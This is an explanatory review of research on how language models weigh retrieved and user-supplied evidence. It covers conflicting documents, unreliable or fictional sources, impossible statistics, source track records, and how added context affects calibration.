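A system that searches the news will often retrieve copies of the same article. In a sample of 200,000 English news articles from 2017 to 2019, Metales and colleagues linked 18.9% to a near-identical article at another outlet. Most of the matches they examined came from news agencies, newspapers with the same owner, or syndication. Their software compared exact wording and detected none of the 600 articles that they had language models rewrite.

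### When the user and the database disagree

Users also supply evidence, for instance by pasting in an article or stating what they believe. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when this evidence contradicts a retrieved passage in *LLMs Trust Humans More, That's a Problem!*. They gave each model reading-comprehension questions based on Wikipedia, along with two passages per question, one with the right answer and one with a wrong answer substituted for it. They presented one passage as a database result and the other as part of the user's message.

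The six models, from 2023 and 2024, answered wrongly between 2.5% and 10.5% of the time when the database supplied the false passage, and between 11.6% and 32.8% when the user did. Llama 3 8B, added later, showed a similar gap (6.1% and 21.5%). Reversing the order of the passages left a gap in all six original models, though it almost closed for Vicuna.

Li and colleagues call this authority bias, by analogy with people's deference to authority figures. A simpler explanation for at least part of it is that the model may have been following an instruction about where to look. The user's message had told it to read "the following paragraphs" and answer the question, and those paragraphs were the user's own.

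Li and colleagues then tried several remedies. Fine-tuning did little against the most plausible false answers. Asking the models to pick the more credible passage first did not work either, because they picked correctly only 49% to 59% of the time when told the source of each passage, which is close to chance. An outside check helped more. It found the sentences that contradicted each other, looked them up with Google and gave the model a factuality score for each side. For Llama 3 8B, this cut the gap between user and database errors from 15.4 to 5.3 points.

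Newer models do not always favor the user's claim over another source's. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) tested Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two versions of GPT-5.6 (Terra and Luna) on difficult multiple-choice questions that the models could answer correctly. The user supported one wrong answer and another source supported a different one. When the models changed their answer, they sided more often with the source if the prompt presented it as trustworthy, such as an expert or a reference work. In separate tests with a single claim, the models still gave more weight to the user than to a neutral third party.

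The two studies are compatible, because Li and colleagues' database came with no description of its quality. Shapira and colleagues also found little sign that the models were trying to please the user. A user's false claim had about the same effect when the models were told that the user would never see the answer.

In a further comparison, half of the claims corrected an answer the model had got wrong. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's claim 21% of the time and the trustworthy source's claim 27% of the time, compared with 78% and 98% for Claude Sonnet 5. Opus 5 looks much less gullible, but it also did not adopt many corrections from good sources, and neither result shows an ability to separate good claims from bad ones.

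It may be hard to make a model resist users without also making it less open to good sources. Shapira and colleagues set to zero 1,000 of the billions of weights in Llama 3.1 8B, choosing ones that supported agreement with the user. The model gave in to users less often, but it also accepted fewer corrections from reliable sources. The same happened with Qwen2.5 7B.

### Whether the answer mentions the disagreement

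A model that cannot tell which page is right can still tell the reader that the pages disagree. This is not always the best response, since some disagreements have a clear resolution. Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *DRAGged into Conflicts*, built a benchmark called CONFLICTS to test whether models respond in the right way. They collected Google results for 458 queries, and trained annotators sorted the queries by the kind of disagreement they found:

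| Kind of disagreement | Queries | What the answer should do |
|---|---|---|
| None | 161 | Answer directly, without added doubt |
| Complementary information | 115 | Combine the partial answers |
| Conflicting opinions or research | 115 | Describe the debate neutrally |
| Outdated information | 62 | Give the most recent answer |
| Misinformation | 5 | Disregard the wrong source |

The researchers chose queries that were likely to produce conflicts, so the proportions are not typical of web searches. Even so, only five queries involved misinformation, perhaps because search engines rank such pages low. A model that searches the web may need to handle outdated figures and real controversies more often than the planted falsehoods that most experiments use.

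With an ordinary prompt, Gemma 3 27B, Qwen 2.5 72B, GPT-4o and three versions of Gemini Flash included the correct answer 87% to 92% of the time on queries that had one, but they handled the disagreement between documents properly only 59% to 68% of the time. Another language model judged how they handled it, and that model agreed with people on 89 of 100 test cases. For example, one answer about the television series *Prison Break* gave the correct premiere date for its fifth season, then added the wrong date from another page as if both were true.

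Models had the most trouble when the documents gave conflicting opinions. Gemini 2.5 Flash, with its reasoning mode on, described the debate properly for 36.2% of these queries and often gave only one side. When a prompt told it to name the kind of conflict before answering, the figure rose to 73.3%. The same prompt slightly lowered its score on queries with no conflict, from 78.4% to 74.7%. Models already tended to express needless doubt on those queries, so a general instruction to hedge could make good answers worse.

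When asked about disagreements between documents, the models in Naphade's tests detected them about 90% of the time. They were much worse at explaining their own answers. When asked which document's removal would change its decision most, Llama 3.1 70B named the right one for 26% of questions. With about nine documents per question, random guessing would be right roughly 11% of the time.

Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026), in *ConflictScore*, developed a measure of how far an answer ignores disagreement among its sources. Earlier measures typically pass a claim if any document supports it, so an answer can get full marks while ignoring every page that contradicts it. ConflictScore works in three steps:

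1. A language model splits the answer into single factual claims.
2. It compares each claim with each document and labels the document as supporting, contradicting or irrelevant. Partial support counts as support.
3. A claim counts as conflicted if at least one document supports it and at least one contradicts it.

The first version of the score is the share of an answer's claims that are conflicted, so an answer with four conflicted claims out of six scores 0.67. The second version measures how strong the opposition is. For each claim, it divides the number of contradicting documents by the number that either support or contradict it, then averages the results. A claim with three documents for it and one against scores 0.25. Lower is better in both versions.

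Because partial support counts, a careful answer can score well even when its sources disagree. For example, a page about severe allergies conflicts with the claim that everyone should get vaccinated, but every page gives some support to the claim that most people should, with exceptions for certain medical conditions.

Liu and colleagues had GPT-5.4-Mini, GPT-5.4-Nano and Qwen3-32B write three-paragraph reports on 100 contested topics from Wan and colleagues' collection. Between 51% and 54% of the claims were conflicted. Telling the models to hedge and acknowledge disagreement lowered that share by less than two percentage points for each model. More detailed rules did no better, and raised Qwen3-32B's share to 56%.

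These figures probably overstate the problem. If a report states that one study found a risk and another found none, the first step may split the sentence into two claims, each contradicted by some of the documents. A balanced report could then score badly. ConflictScore also gives every document equal weight. A report that rightly rejects an unreliable page gets a worse score than one that includes the page's view, so a low score doesn't show that a model has weighed its sources well.

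The measure may be more useful as a warning to the model. Liu and colleagues had four models answer TruthfulQA questions with ten Google results each, told them which claims were in conflict, and asked them to answer again. Accuracy rose by 1 to 4 points. A prompt that only asked the models to be careful with the evidence produced part of this gain.

The second attempt sometimes replaced a right answer with a wrong one. When asked whether it is illegal to chew gum in Singapore, one model first answered correctly that only importing and selling it are illegal. After the warning, it switched to the wrong answer because several official-looking pages stated that chewing was banned too. The warning mentioned the disagreement but didn't indicate which pages were reliable.

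## Recognising a weak source without discounting it

A warning that sources disagree helps little unless the model can identify the more reliable one. When asked directly, language models can usually do this, or explain what is wrong with a statistic. But when the same models answer a question from those sources, the weak source may influence the answer as much as if they had not recognised its weakness.

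Three experiments have measured this gap, each using a different sign of weakness: the kind of website a document comes from, an impossible statistic, and a source's record of mistakes.

### Encyclopedias, forums and fan fiction

In *The SMeL Test* (short for Synthetic Media Literacy), Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025) checked whether models apply the rules of thumb people use on the web, such as trusting an encyclopedia over an anonymous post. They invented government agencies, famous crimes and natural disasters, and had GPT-4o write documents about them in the style of seven kinds of source. From most to least trustworthy, these were Encyclopaedia Britannica, the New York Times, Wikipedia, the discussion site Reddit, the unmoderated forum 4chan, the amateur fiction site fanfiction.net, and rambling conspiracy texts of unknown origin. Each document came with a web address or the label "unknown".

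One invented agency has a budget of $11 billion in the encyclopedia article, but in the fan fiction a tired mother remembers reading somewhere that the budget is $9.5 billion.

The test has three tasks, each with some irrelevant web pages mixed in:

- **Ignoring a dubious source.** The model gets one document from 4chan, fanfiction.net or an unknown author, and a question that only this document answers. It should reply "I don't know".
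- **Resolving a contradiction.** The model gets a reliable and an unreliable document that give slightly different figures, and should report the reliable one.
- **Filtering.** The model writes a factual summary from a reliable and an unreliable document. Using the fact that appears only in the unreliable one counts as an error.

Every prompt told the model to disregard untrustworthy documents. The table gives error rates in per cent when the weak source was fan fiction and the good source, if any, was the encyclopedia.

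| Model | Fan fiction alone | Contradiction | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.8 | 24.3 | 29.5 |
| o4-mini | 96.7 | 2.3 | 33.5 |
| o3 | 99.8 | 2.8 | 48.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.3 | 6.7 | 6.7 |

Every model had an error rate of at least 35% on the first task with each of the three weak sources. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the lowest rates, with 37% for 4chan and 47% for the unknown author. The other models repeated the weak source's figure more than 90% of the time.

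The first two columns show the gap most clearly. OpenAI's o3 almost always repeated the story's figure when it had no other source, and almost never chose it over the encyclopedia's. So o3 could distinguish the two sources, but a source's low rank did not stop it from answering.

### Whether silence is the right answer

Abstaining is the best reply under the first task's instructions, which told models to abstain unless they were confident and to ignore any source that was not clearly trustworthy. Without those instructions, the best reply depends on the source. Someone writing a story has no reason to get a budget right, so a figure in a story is almost no evidence. A 4chan post, however, may come from somebody who knows the budget. If the budget could be any of a thousand figures and the poster is right one time in three, the posted figure is far more likely than any other, though it is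 still probably wrong.

A helpful reply might give the figure, name the source, and add that nothing reliable confirms it, but the scoring counts anything other than abstention as an error. No version of the task has a good source as the only relevant document, so a model that always replied "I don't know" would get full marks.

In a test on real news, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes identified the more reliable source but did not use its answer. Ahdritz and Kleiman paired 413 Reuters articles with articles on the same events from unreliable sites, and inserted a trivial contradiction into each pair, such as the colour of Colin Powell's shirt. Gemini failed to give the Reuters version in 24% of the cases it saw. Most of these failures were excess caution, since it answered "I don't know" in 22% of cases and rarely chose the wrong version. When the researchers asked it to explain, it typically wrote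 that the documents conflicted and that the Reuters one was more trustworthy.

### How much reasoning helped

Ahdritz and Kleiman report that reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, did better on all three tasks, but OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini had a clear advantage only on contradictions. They failed the first task about as often as GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model. On summaries, o3 did worse than GPT-4o in 11 of the 12 pairings of a reliable and an unreliable source. Gemini 2.5 Pro, also a reasoning model, did best on both the first task and summaries, so something other than reasoning must account for part of the difference.

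A model's written reasoning also shows how a weak source can end up in its answer. In its reasoning for one summary, Gemini wrote early on that fan fiction is creative writing and that it should use the document with caution, if at all. Its draft then mentioned that the agency might run grant programmes, an idea that came only from the story. The final summary named the story's Climate Resilience Grant Program. According to Ahdritz and Kleiman, Gemini often stopped following its own warnings as its reasoning went on.

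Some of the errors are debatable. The highest error rates on the summary task involved Reddit, whose facts appeared in 57% to 87% of the summaries by the four models in the table. Many Reddit posts are accurate, so including a fact from one is a smaller fault than including a line from a story. The models also sometimes identified the subjects as possibly fictional, which may have changed how carefully they did the task.

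### A statistic that cannot be true

A reader can judge a source by its website's name or by faults in its content, such as an impossible statistic. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) tested whether models discount such statistics. They ran more than a million trials with Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4, Qwen3 32B and OLMo 3.1 32B Think.

Each trial was a workplace chat in which four sources gave conflicting estimates. In one scenario, the staff of an investment firm discuss what share of its customers a start-up keeps. A senior partner, a bank, a company that buys from the start-up, and an analyst each offer a figure, and someone asks the AI assistant for its best estimate. The researchers varied how the analyst presented a figure of, say, 75%:

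- as a bare number
- with a sound description of the method (18 months of sales data on 2,400 accounts)
- with the same description and a valid 95% confidence interval of 72% to 78%
- with the same description and an impossible interval of 74.97% to 75.03%
- with technical jargon that does not suit the task, with or without statistics.

A confidence interval shows how far chance could have shifted an estimate. For a figure of 75% based on 2,400 accounts, the interval should extend about 1.7 percentage points either way. An interval of 0.03 points either way would require about eight million accounts.

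To measure the analyst's influence, Pradhan and Goley used a Source Preference Index:

SPI = (ŷ − c) / (a − c)

Here ŷ is the model's estimate, a is the analyst's figure, and c is the average of the other three. A model that ignores the analyst scores 0, and one that adopts the analyst's figure scores 1. In one trial the analyst reported 49% with an impossibly narrow interval, while the others reported 85%, 82% and 80%, an average of 82.3%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote in its reasoning that the interval was suspicious, but it still decided to give the analyst significant weight and settled on 52% to 55%. An estimate of 54% gives (54 − 82.3) / (49 − 82.3) = 0.85, which is 85% of the way from the other sources' average to the analyst's figure.

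When the analyst disagreed with everyone else, a sound description of the method moved the models' estimates most of the way towards the analyst's figure, and valid statistics moved them further. Impossible statistics should have added nothing, but they added about 74% as much as valid ones, averaged over all models and scenarios. Unsuitable jargon, however, had little more influence than a bare number.

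Hints of a conflict of interest had almost no effect on the language models' answers. In some trials a source's message mentioned, for instance, that the analyst had built the model when bringing the start-up to the firm. Such hints shifted the SPI by an average of 0.02, while adding a sound method and valid statistics to a bare number shifted it by 0.45.

### Where recognition and use come apart

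The 74% is an average over three flaws of very different difficulty. In the second scenario, about the return on an advertising campaign, the analyst reports a probability of 0.00003, which is lower than the experiment could have produced. The experiment covered 14 regions, seven with the adverts and seven without. There are 3,432 ways to split the regions like that, so the standard test cannot give a probability below 1 in 3,432, or about 0.0003. In the third scenario, about the spread of a disease, the correlation between sewage samples and clinical cases is 0.97, while the highest in the published literature is about 0.87.

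The researchers also showed the models each claim on its own and told them to act as a statistical reviewer and look for problems. All six models criticised every claim, including the valid ones, so the useful measure is how often a model named the actual flaw.

The table shows that figure next to the analyst's share of influence in the chat. The share is how far the model's estimate moves when the analyst switches between a high and a low figure, as a percentage of the movement that all four sources cause. If the model weighted the four sources equally, the analyst's share would be 25%.

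| Model and scenario | Named the flaw when shown alone | Influence, no statistics | Influence, valid statistics | Influence, impossible statistics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, customers | 100% | 60% | 72% | 60% |
| Opus 4.5, advertising | 15% | 66% | 77% | 80% |
| Opus 4.5, disease | 96% | 74% | 75% | 84% |
| GPT-5.4, customers | 100% | 45% | 62% | 46% |
| GPT-5.4, advertising | 23% | 67% | 72% | 76% |
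| GPT-5.4, disease | 20% | 61% | 69% | 76% |

In the customer scenario, both models gave the impossible interval no more weight than no statistics at all, as Pradhan and Goley would expect of a rational reader. Sonnet 4.5 did the same, while the other three models gave it some weight. In the advertising scenario, the impossible statistic had its full effect, but hardly any model could identify the flaw even when looking for it, so the models lacked the statistical knowledge rather than failing to apply it.

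Opus 4.5 in the disease scenario is the clearest case of a model recognising a weak source without discounting it. It named the flaw 96% of the time when shown the claim alone, yet in the chat the analyst had more influence when citing the impossible correlation than when citing the valid one. Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 behaved similarly.

The models might have moved their estimates towards a precise number without rating its source as credible. To test this, the researchers asked them which source they would rely on most, without asking for an estimate. When the analyst stood alone in the customer scenario, Opus 4.5 chose the analyst 98% of the time with the valid interval and 52% of the time with the impossible one. In the disease scenario, the corresponding figures were 98% and 100%. The models did rate the source as credible, except where the flaw was easy to see.

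The written reasoning suggests that the models usually do not check the interval, and often endorse the analyst even when they do. In the customer scenario, the five models with visible reasoning questioned the impossible interval in 12% to 29% of trials, and in the other two scenarios in no more than about 6%. When they did question the interval, they still endorsed the analyst in roughly half to three quarters of cases. For example, OLMo wrote that such precision was unrealistic and might reflect an error or manipulation of the analysis, but that the user had provided the data. It then answered 75%, the same figure as the analyst. These percentages of trials and cases are rough because another language model classified the reasoning, and it agreed only moderately with a human reader on what counts as questioning.

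### Telling the model what to check

When a model estimates from four claims instead of reviewing one, it sees more sources and nobody asks it to look for errors. Pradhan and Goley therefore added three kinds of instruction to the estimation chat. The first told the model to evaluate all sources critically, which did not help. The second told it to verify that each source's statistics were consistent. The third was a checklist of the kinds of flaw used in the experiment: precision too great for the sample, correlations above known limits, and methods unsuited to the study. The checklist ended by telling the model to give less weight to any source that failed, however authoritative it sounded.

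The checklist is a best case, since a real user would not know which flaws to name. The table shows the analyst's SPI with and without the checklist when the analyst appeared alone.

| Model | Impossible statistics: before → after | Valid statistics: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 0.67 → 0.28 | 0.68 → 0.50 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 0.64 → 0.19 | 0.72 → 0.42 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 0.39 → 0.38 | 0.40 → 0.52 |
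| GPT-5.4 | 0.48 → 0.26 | 0.58 → 0.54 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.24 → 0.36 | 0.24 → 0.48 |
| OLMo 3.1 | 0.65 → 0.70 | 0.71 → 0.81 |

Pradhan and Goley conclude that no instruction got models to tell bad evidence from good, only to distrust evidence in general. Every model that trusted the impossible statistics meaningfully less also trusted the valid ones less. Sonnet 4.5's trust in the valid statistics fell by a substantial 0.30.

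The paper's conclusion is somewhat harsher than its results justify. With the checklist, all six models separated valid from impossible statistics more than before. GPT-5.4 came close to the ideal, with a drop of 0.22 for the impossible statistics and 0.04 for the valid ones. The smaller models, Qwen and OLMo, failed in a different way. They trusted the analyst more whether the statistics were valid or impossible, perhaps because the checklist drew attention to the only source with statistics.

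One likely reason a list of specific faults makes a model distrust sound evidence is that models asked to find faults tend to find some. When they acted as reviewers, they criticised every valid claim. The checks are also hard to apply. The "valid" correlation in the disease scenario is 0.71, and the researchers estimate that the limit for such data is between 0.62 and 0.75, so a strict reader could reject it. With a checklist of what to look for, the model still has to do the calculation and decide how much the result matters.

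### What happens inside the model

Pradhan and Goley also looked for traces of these judgements inside Qwen3 32B and OLMo 3.1. Each of a model's 64 layers turns the text into long lists of numbers called activations. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property of the text from these activations. To build one, the researchers averaged the activations for each of two kinds of prompt, such as those with sound method and those with unsuitable jargon, and subtracted one average from the other. They then tested whether this difference could sort new prompts from another scenario into the same two kinds. If it can, the model represents the property generally, not just as particular words.

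A score of 0.5 means that the probe does no better than chance, and 1 means that it sorts perfectly. The probe for sound method scored 0.83 in Qwen and 0.92 in OLMo. The probe for valid statistics scored 0.52 and 0.56, which is close to chance. So the models had a general representation of whether a method suited its task, but none of whether the numbers were possible.

When the prompt contained only the claim, probes for valid statistics did much better, averaging 0.87 and 0.88. The researchers infer that other sources suppress the signal, but two details weaken that inference. First, the single-claim scores count a probe as successful even if it gets every case backwards, which often happened when probes were transferred between the disease scenario and the others. So even with a single claim, the models had no one signal for impossible numbers that was shared across scenarios. Second,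 within the customer scenario, a probe could still pick out the impossible interval almost perfectly from OLMo's activations during the four-source chat, so the model had the information, but in a form specific to that scenario.

A probe can show that information is present in a model without showing that the model uses it. To test whether Qwen uses the information, the researchers used causal tracing. They added random noise to the words in which the analyst described the method and statistics, which disturbed Qwen's estimate. They then restored the original activations one layer at a time and measured how much of the original estimate came back. If restoring a layer brings the estimate back, that layer influences the answer.

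The analyst's description had a strong influence when no other source agreed with the analyst, and almost none when most other sources did. The results for valid and impossible statistics were nearly identical, and no component of the network that the researchers examined counteracted the impossible ones. The researchers made Qwen answer without reasoning in this test, so the tracing provides little evidence about what happens during long reasoning. In the chats, though, none of the four models that could run with or without reasoning separated valid from impossible statistics any better with it.

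OLMo 3's developers publish versions of the model from successive stages of its later training, so Pradhan and Goley could check when the problem arises. The first version had learned from example answers, the second also from preferences between answers, and the last two from rewards for solving problems whose answers a program can check. Across the four versions, the gap in SPI between a sound method and unsuitable jargon went from 0.44 to 0.39, 0.53 and 0.61. The gap between valid and impossible statistics went from 0.02 to 0.06. The later stages made the model better at judging how an analysis reads, but barely better at checking its numbers. Preference training did not create this weakness, since it was already in the first version. Pradhan and Goley suspect it comes from the original training text, in which published statistics are nearly always consistent.

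### Two sources exchange their records

A model needs arithmetic to spot an impossible statistic, and some knowledge of a site to judge a source by its web address. Zhang and colleagues removed both difficulties by stating each source's track record in the text. They wrote 500 fictional cases, with questions such as whether a binder is in the upper or the lower cabinet at two o'clock. Two sources disagree, and in eight earlier cases one was right seven times and the other four.

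By the odds calculation for the bridge, a source that is right seven times in eight multiplies the odds by 7, and one that is right half the time leaves them unchanged. With nothing else to go on, a model should side with the source that has the better record. The researchers asked each model which source had been right more often and, in a separate conversation, which location the evidence supported. Then they swapped the two records and asked again. They measured the effect as the change, in percentage points, in how often the model chose a given location. A model that always follows the better record scores 100, and one that never changes its choice scores 0.

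The table shows results for nine of the 13 models on the 300 most tightly controlled cases. The last three columns give the effects of other changes, in percentage points.

| Model | Named the better source | Records exchanged | Separate evidence, not shared | Later event | Text order (size only) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 87.2% | 0.3 | 13.7 | 32.2 | 20.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.2% | 0.7 | 8.7 | 52.3 | 43.7 |
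| Qwen3.6-27B | 99.7% | 4.0 | 5.2 | 69.5 | 28.1 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0.0 | 0.4 | 44.2 | 8.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 | 70.2 | 68.2 | 13.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 | 55.0 | 25.3 | 2.3 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73.0 | 18.3 | 58.0 | 5.7 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88.3 | 26.9 | 87.0 | 1.0 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100.0 | 0.7 | 99.8 | 0.2 |

Eight of these models named the better source at least 98.8% of the time, but they differed in how often exchanging the records changed their answers, from never for Qwen3.8-27B to every time for GPT-6 Sol.

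A low score is not strictly an error, since Zhang and colleagues do not mark any choice as correct. Each case also contains a trusted record from earlier in the day, and the sources' current evidence only partly identifies the object, so a model could reasonably give the earlier record a lot of weight. Still, a model that always ignores a track record of seven out of eight is wasting the best information it has about its sources.

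Perhaps some models recognise the better record only superficially. When both sources had identical records, Qwen3.5-27B never identified them as equal, and it recalled both exact scores only about half the time. But this cannot explain why GPT-5.4 barely used the scores, since it reported individual scores correctly 95% of the time.

The other columns show that each model responds differently. If a trusted record dates from ten o'clock, a report about noon should matter more than one about eight in the morning, and every model in the table responded to this at least somewhat. Paragraph order should have no effect, but it moved Qwen3.5-27B by 44 points. GPT-5.4 responded most to whether two reports relied on the same piece of evidence or on separate ones.

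How strongly models respond to whether sources are independent depends on the set-up. GPT-6 Sol hardly responded to independence in the table, but in a simpler comparison it shifted by 42 points when two messengers passed on two records instead of one, while GPT-5.4 shifted by 75 and Claude Opus 4.7 by 27. When one messenger gave the same report twice, Opus 4.7 shifted by 17 points and GPT-6 Sol by 23 in the opposite direction.

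All nine models could do the basic task. When a further trusted record settled the question, each answered correctly at least 96% of the time. They differed only when they had to weigh conflicting evidence.

### Making the record count

Zhang and colleagues then tried to make three Qwen models use information they already had by inserting a passage just before the final question. The passage added no new evidence. The table shows the effect of swapping the records, in percentage points, over all 500 cases.

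| Added before the question | Qwen3.5-9B | Qwen3.5-27B | Qwen3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.4 | 1.0 | 4.6 |
| Irrelevant text of similar length | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| The relevant facts, restated in a paragraph | 0.2 | 25.6 | 13.6 |
| The same facts, organised by source | 0.2 | 25.2 | 17.8 |
| The organised facts and a rule for weighing them | 0.6 | 64.4 | 65.0 |

Restating the facts helped the two larger models, and organising the facts by source added little. The rule made the largest difference, though it did not suggest an answer. The rule was to consider each source's past reliability, the quality and independence of the evidence, and when the events happened, and not to count repeated reports of the same evidence as confirmation.

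The smallest model still ignored the records, but the rule made it 22 points more responsive to whether the evidence was independent, so it could follow part of the advice. Adding even irrelevant text cut the influence of paragraph order by more than half in the two larger models but roughly doubled it in the smallest. With the rule, Qwen3.5-27B was also about 12 points less responsive to the time of events than with the organised facts alone.

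This result looks better than the one from Pradhan and Goley's checklist, but the tasks differ. In Zhang and colleagues' cases, the text states each source's record as a simple count, so the model doesn't have to detect weakness itself. The model must also choose one of two answers even if it has become equally suspicious of both sources, so the test could not reveal the general distrust that the checklist produced.

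### What the newest models change

Across the experiments, a model's opinion of a source when asked is a poor guide to how the source will affect its answers. To find out whether a model discounts weak sources, a developer has to change the source and see whether the answer changes. Noticing a problem during reasoning doesn't ensure that a model will discount the source either, since Gemini 2.5 Pro and most of the models in Pradhan and Goley's chats went on to use sources they had just criticised.

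The studies' findings on reasoning are less consistent. Reasoning was associated with better choices between contradictory documents in the SMeL Test, but made no difference to how models handled impossible statistics. Zhang and colleagues ran the Qwen models without reasoning and the commercial models on their providers' own settings, which may explain part of the difference between the two groups.

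GPT-6 Sol is the clearest exception to the gap. It always used the better track record and could also disregard poor ones. When both sources had the same record, changing that record between four out of eight and seven out of eight shifted its choice by 94 points, compared with 24 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 11 for GPT-5.4. This comes close to selective discernment. Kimi-K2.6 and Grok 4.3 also relied heavily on track records.

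Newer models do not necessarily discount weak sources. Qwen3.8-27B ignored the sources' track records, as Qwen3.5-27B had, although it was much less sensitive to paragraph order. The evidence for GPT-6 Sol comes from cases that state how often each source has been right, which web pages seldom do.

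## How added and longer context affects confidence and error

Most of the experiments described so far gave a model a handful of short documents. A real search may return dozens of pages, many of which don't answer the question. Developers often give the model these pages anyway, because a longer list is more likely to contain the answer. A common worry is that the extra text makes models overconfident, meaning surer of their answers than their accuracy justifies.

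Adding context can mean more passages, a longer input, or passages that do not answer the question. Retrieving more search results usually brings all three at once, but they call for different remedies. A developer can shorten each page if length is the problem, while unhelpful pages require a better search or a filter that removes them before the model reads them.

A model can become more overconfident if its confidence rises while its accuracy stays the same, or if its accuracy falls while its confidence stays the same. Researchers therefore need to measure both to tell whether the gap between them has changed.

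### Measuring confidence

The simplest way to measure a model's confidence is to ask for a percentage along with the answer. ClashEval (Wu et al.) instead used the probability the model assigned to the words of its answer. Another method is to ask the same question many times and count how often the model gives the same answer. Stated confidence matters most in practice because it is normally the only measure a user sees.

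A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that answers given with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time. The usual measure of the mismatch is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort the answers into bands by confidence and find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each band. They then average the gaps, giving more weight to bands with more answers:

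ECE = Σ (n_b / N) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here N is the total number of answers and n_b is the number in band b. Suppose a model gives 100 answers. It states 90% confidence for 80 of them, and 48 of those (60%) are right, a gap of 0.3. It states 60% confidence for the other 20, and 10 of those (50%) are right, a gap of 0.1. The ECE is 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.26.

ECE ignores the direction of each gap between confidence and accuracy, so an underconfident model can score as badly as an overconfident one. It also does not show whether confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The model in the example was right 58 times out of 100. If it had stated 58% confidence every time, its ECE would be zero, but a user could not tell which answers to check. Researchers therefore often also report AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly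 chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 means confidence is no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. In the example, AUROC is 0.53, counting ties as half.

### Overconfidence with only three passages

Small models can be badly overconfident when given very little text. *NOVA* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, and versions of a Llama and a Qwen model trained to imitate the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The models answered questions from four test sets, with three Wikipedia passages retrieved by one of two search tools. Their average expected calibration error (ECE) was between 0.41 and 0.58. It was lower on a set of yes-or-no questions (0.17 to 0.27) and highest on Bamboogle, whose questions require the model to combine facts (0.57 to 0.76).

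Models like these are also overconfident without documents, so retrieval may not be the cause. The training that turns a model into a chat assistant may be partly responsible. Chhikara (2025), in *Mind the Confidence Gap*, asked six models difficult factual questions with no supporting text and found an ECE of 0.80 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.45 for GPT-4o. When the prompt also listed four possible answers, one of them right, the figures fell to 0.37 and 0.04. This was a multiple-choice test rather than retrieval, but it shows that added text can improve calibration when it includes the right answer.

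Liu and colleagues tested how unhelpful passages affect two of their models, Llama 3.1 8B and the DeepSeek version of Llama, by giving them a gold passage either alone or with two passages written by Gemini 2.5 Pro. Expected calibration error (ECE) rose most when the two added passages were counterfactual. The models made more errors in that condition, but their confidence stayed about the same as with the gold passage alone.

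Average confidence rose when the two extra passages were irrelevant, or on topic but without the answer. ECE also rose, but less than with counterfactual passages. Confidence became less reliable for telling right answers from wrong ones, and this effect was larger with plainly irrelevant passages than with on-topic ones.

Liu and colleagues suggest that the models became falsely certain simply because they had more information. This is plausible, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of added information. The models read one passage in the first condition and three in the others, so the number of passages and the length of the input changed along with the passages' relevance. A condition with three gold passages, or with one gold passage and some blank space, would have helped separate these effects.

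### Training models to disregard unhelpful passages

Liu and colleagues then wrote three rules for how a model should behave:

- If any retrieved passage is counterfactual, the model should answer from memory, with the confidence it would have without documents.
- If some passages are irrelevant, they should change neither the answer nor the confidence.
- If no passage contains the answer, the model should again answer from memory.

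To teach the rules, the researchers gave each model questions with one of three mixtures of passages: a gold passage with at least one counterfactual passage, a gold passage with unhelpful ones, or unhelpful passages only. The model wrote several responses to each question, each with a judgement of every passage, a judgement of the whole group, an answer and a confidence level. The researchers kept only responses in which the model judged the passages correctly and took account of the relevant rule. From these, they chose the ones with confidence closest to 100% for a right answer or 0% for a wrong one. This left about 2,000 examples for fine-tuning.

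The table gives average ECE over the four test sets, with three passages per question.

| Model | Ordinary prompt | Rules in the prompt | Trained on answers and confidence only | Full training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.27 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.26 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (Llama 8B) | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.31 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (Qwen 7B) | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.52 | 0.34 |

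Full training lowered ECE by 0.11 on average, and by 0.08 in a test with five passages. Putting the rules in the prompt, without any training, achieved about half of the 0.11 reduction. Training on answers and confidence alone made both DeepSeek models worse, so learning to judge the passages probably matters. With passages from a real search tool, the method cut ECE by 39%, but all four models in the table still had an ECE above 0.25, which Liu and colleagues describe as unsatisfactory.

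The rule about counterfactual passages has a serious drawback. Liu and colleagues justify it by saying that a model cannot reliably determine whether outside evidence is correct. Yet in their training examples of conflict, one of the passages is always right. If the model does not know the answer, falling back on memory makes it guess at a question the passages could have answered, though ideally with low confidence. The rule also keeps a current page from correcting the model's outdated knowledge whenever an outdated page is retrieved with it. And anyone who can get one false page into the search results could make the model ignore all the correct ones.

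For a small model that cannot tell good pages from bad, lowering its confidence may be the best it can do. Stronger models can do better than that. In RAGSTRESS, Claude Opus 4.6 performed better when given articles that contradicted themselves than when answering from memory, and the fallback rule would have lost that gain.

### When no passage contains the answer

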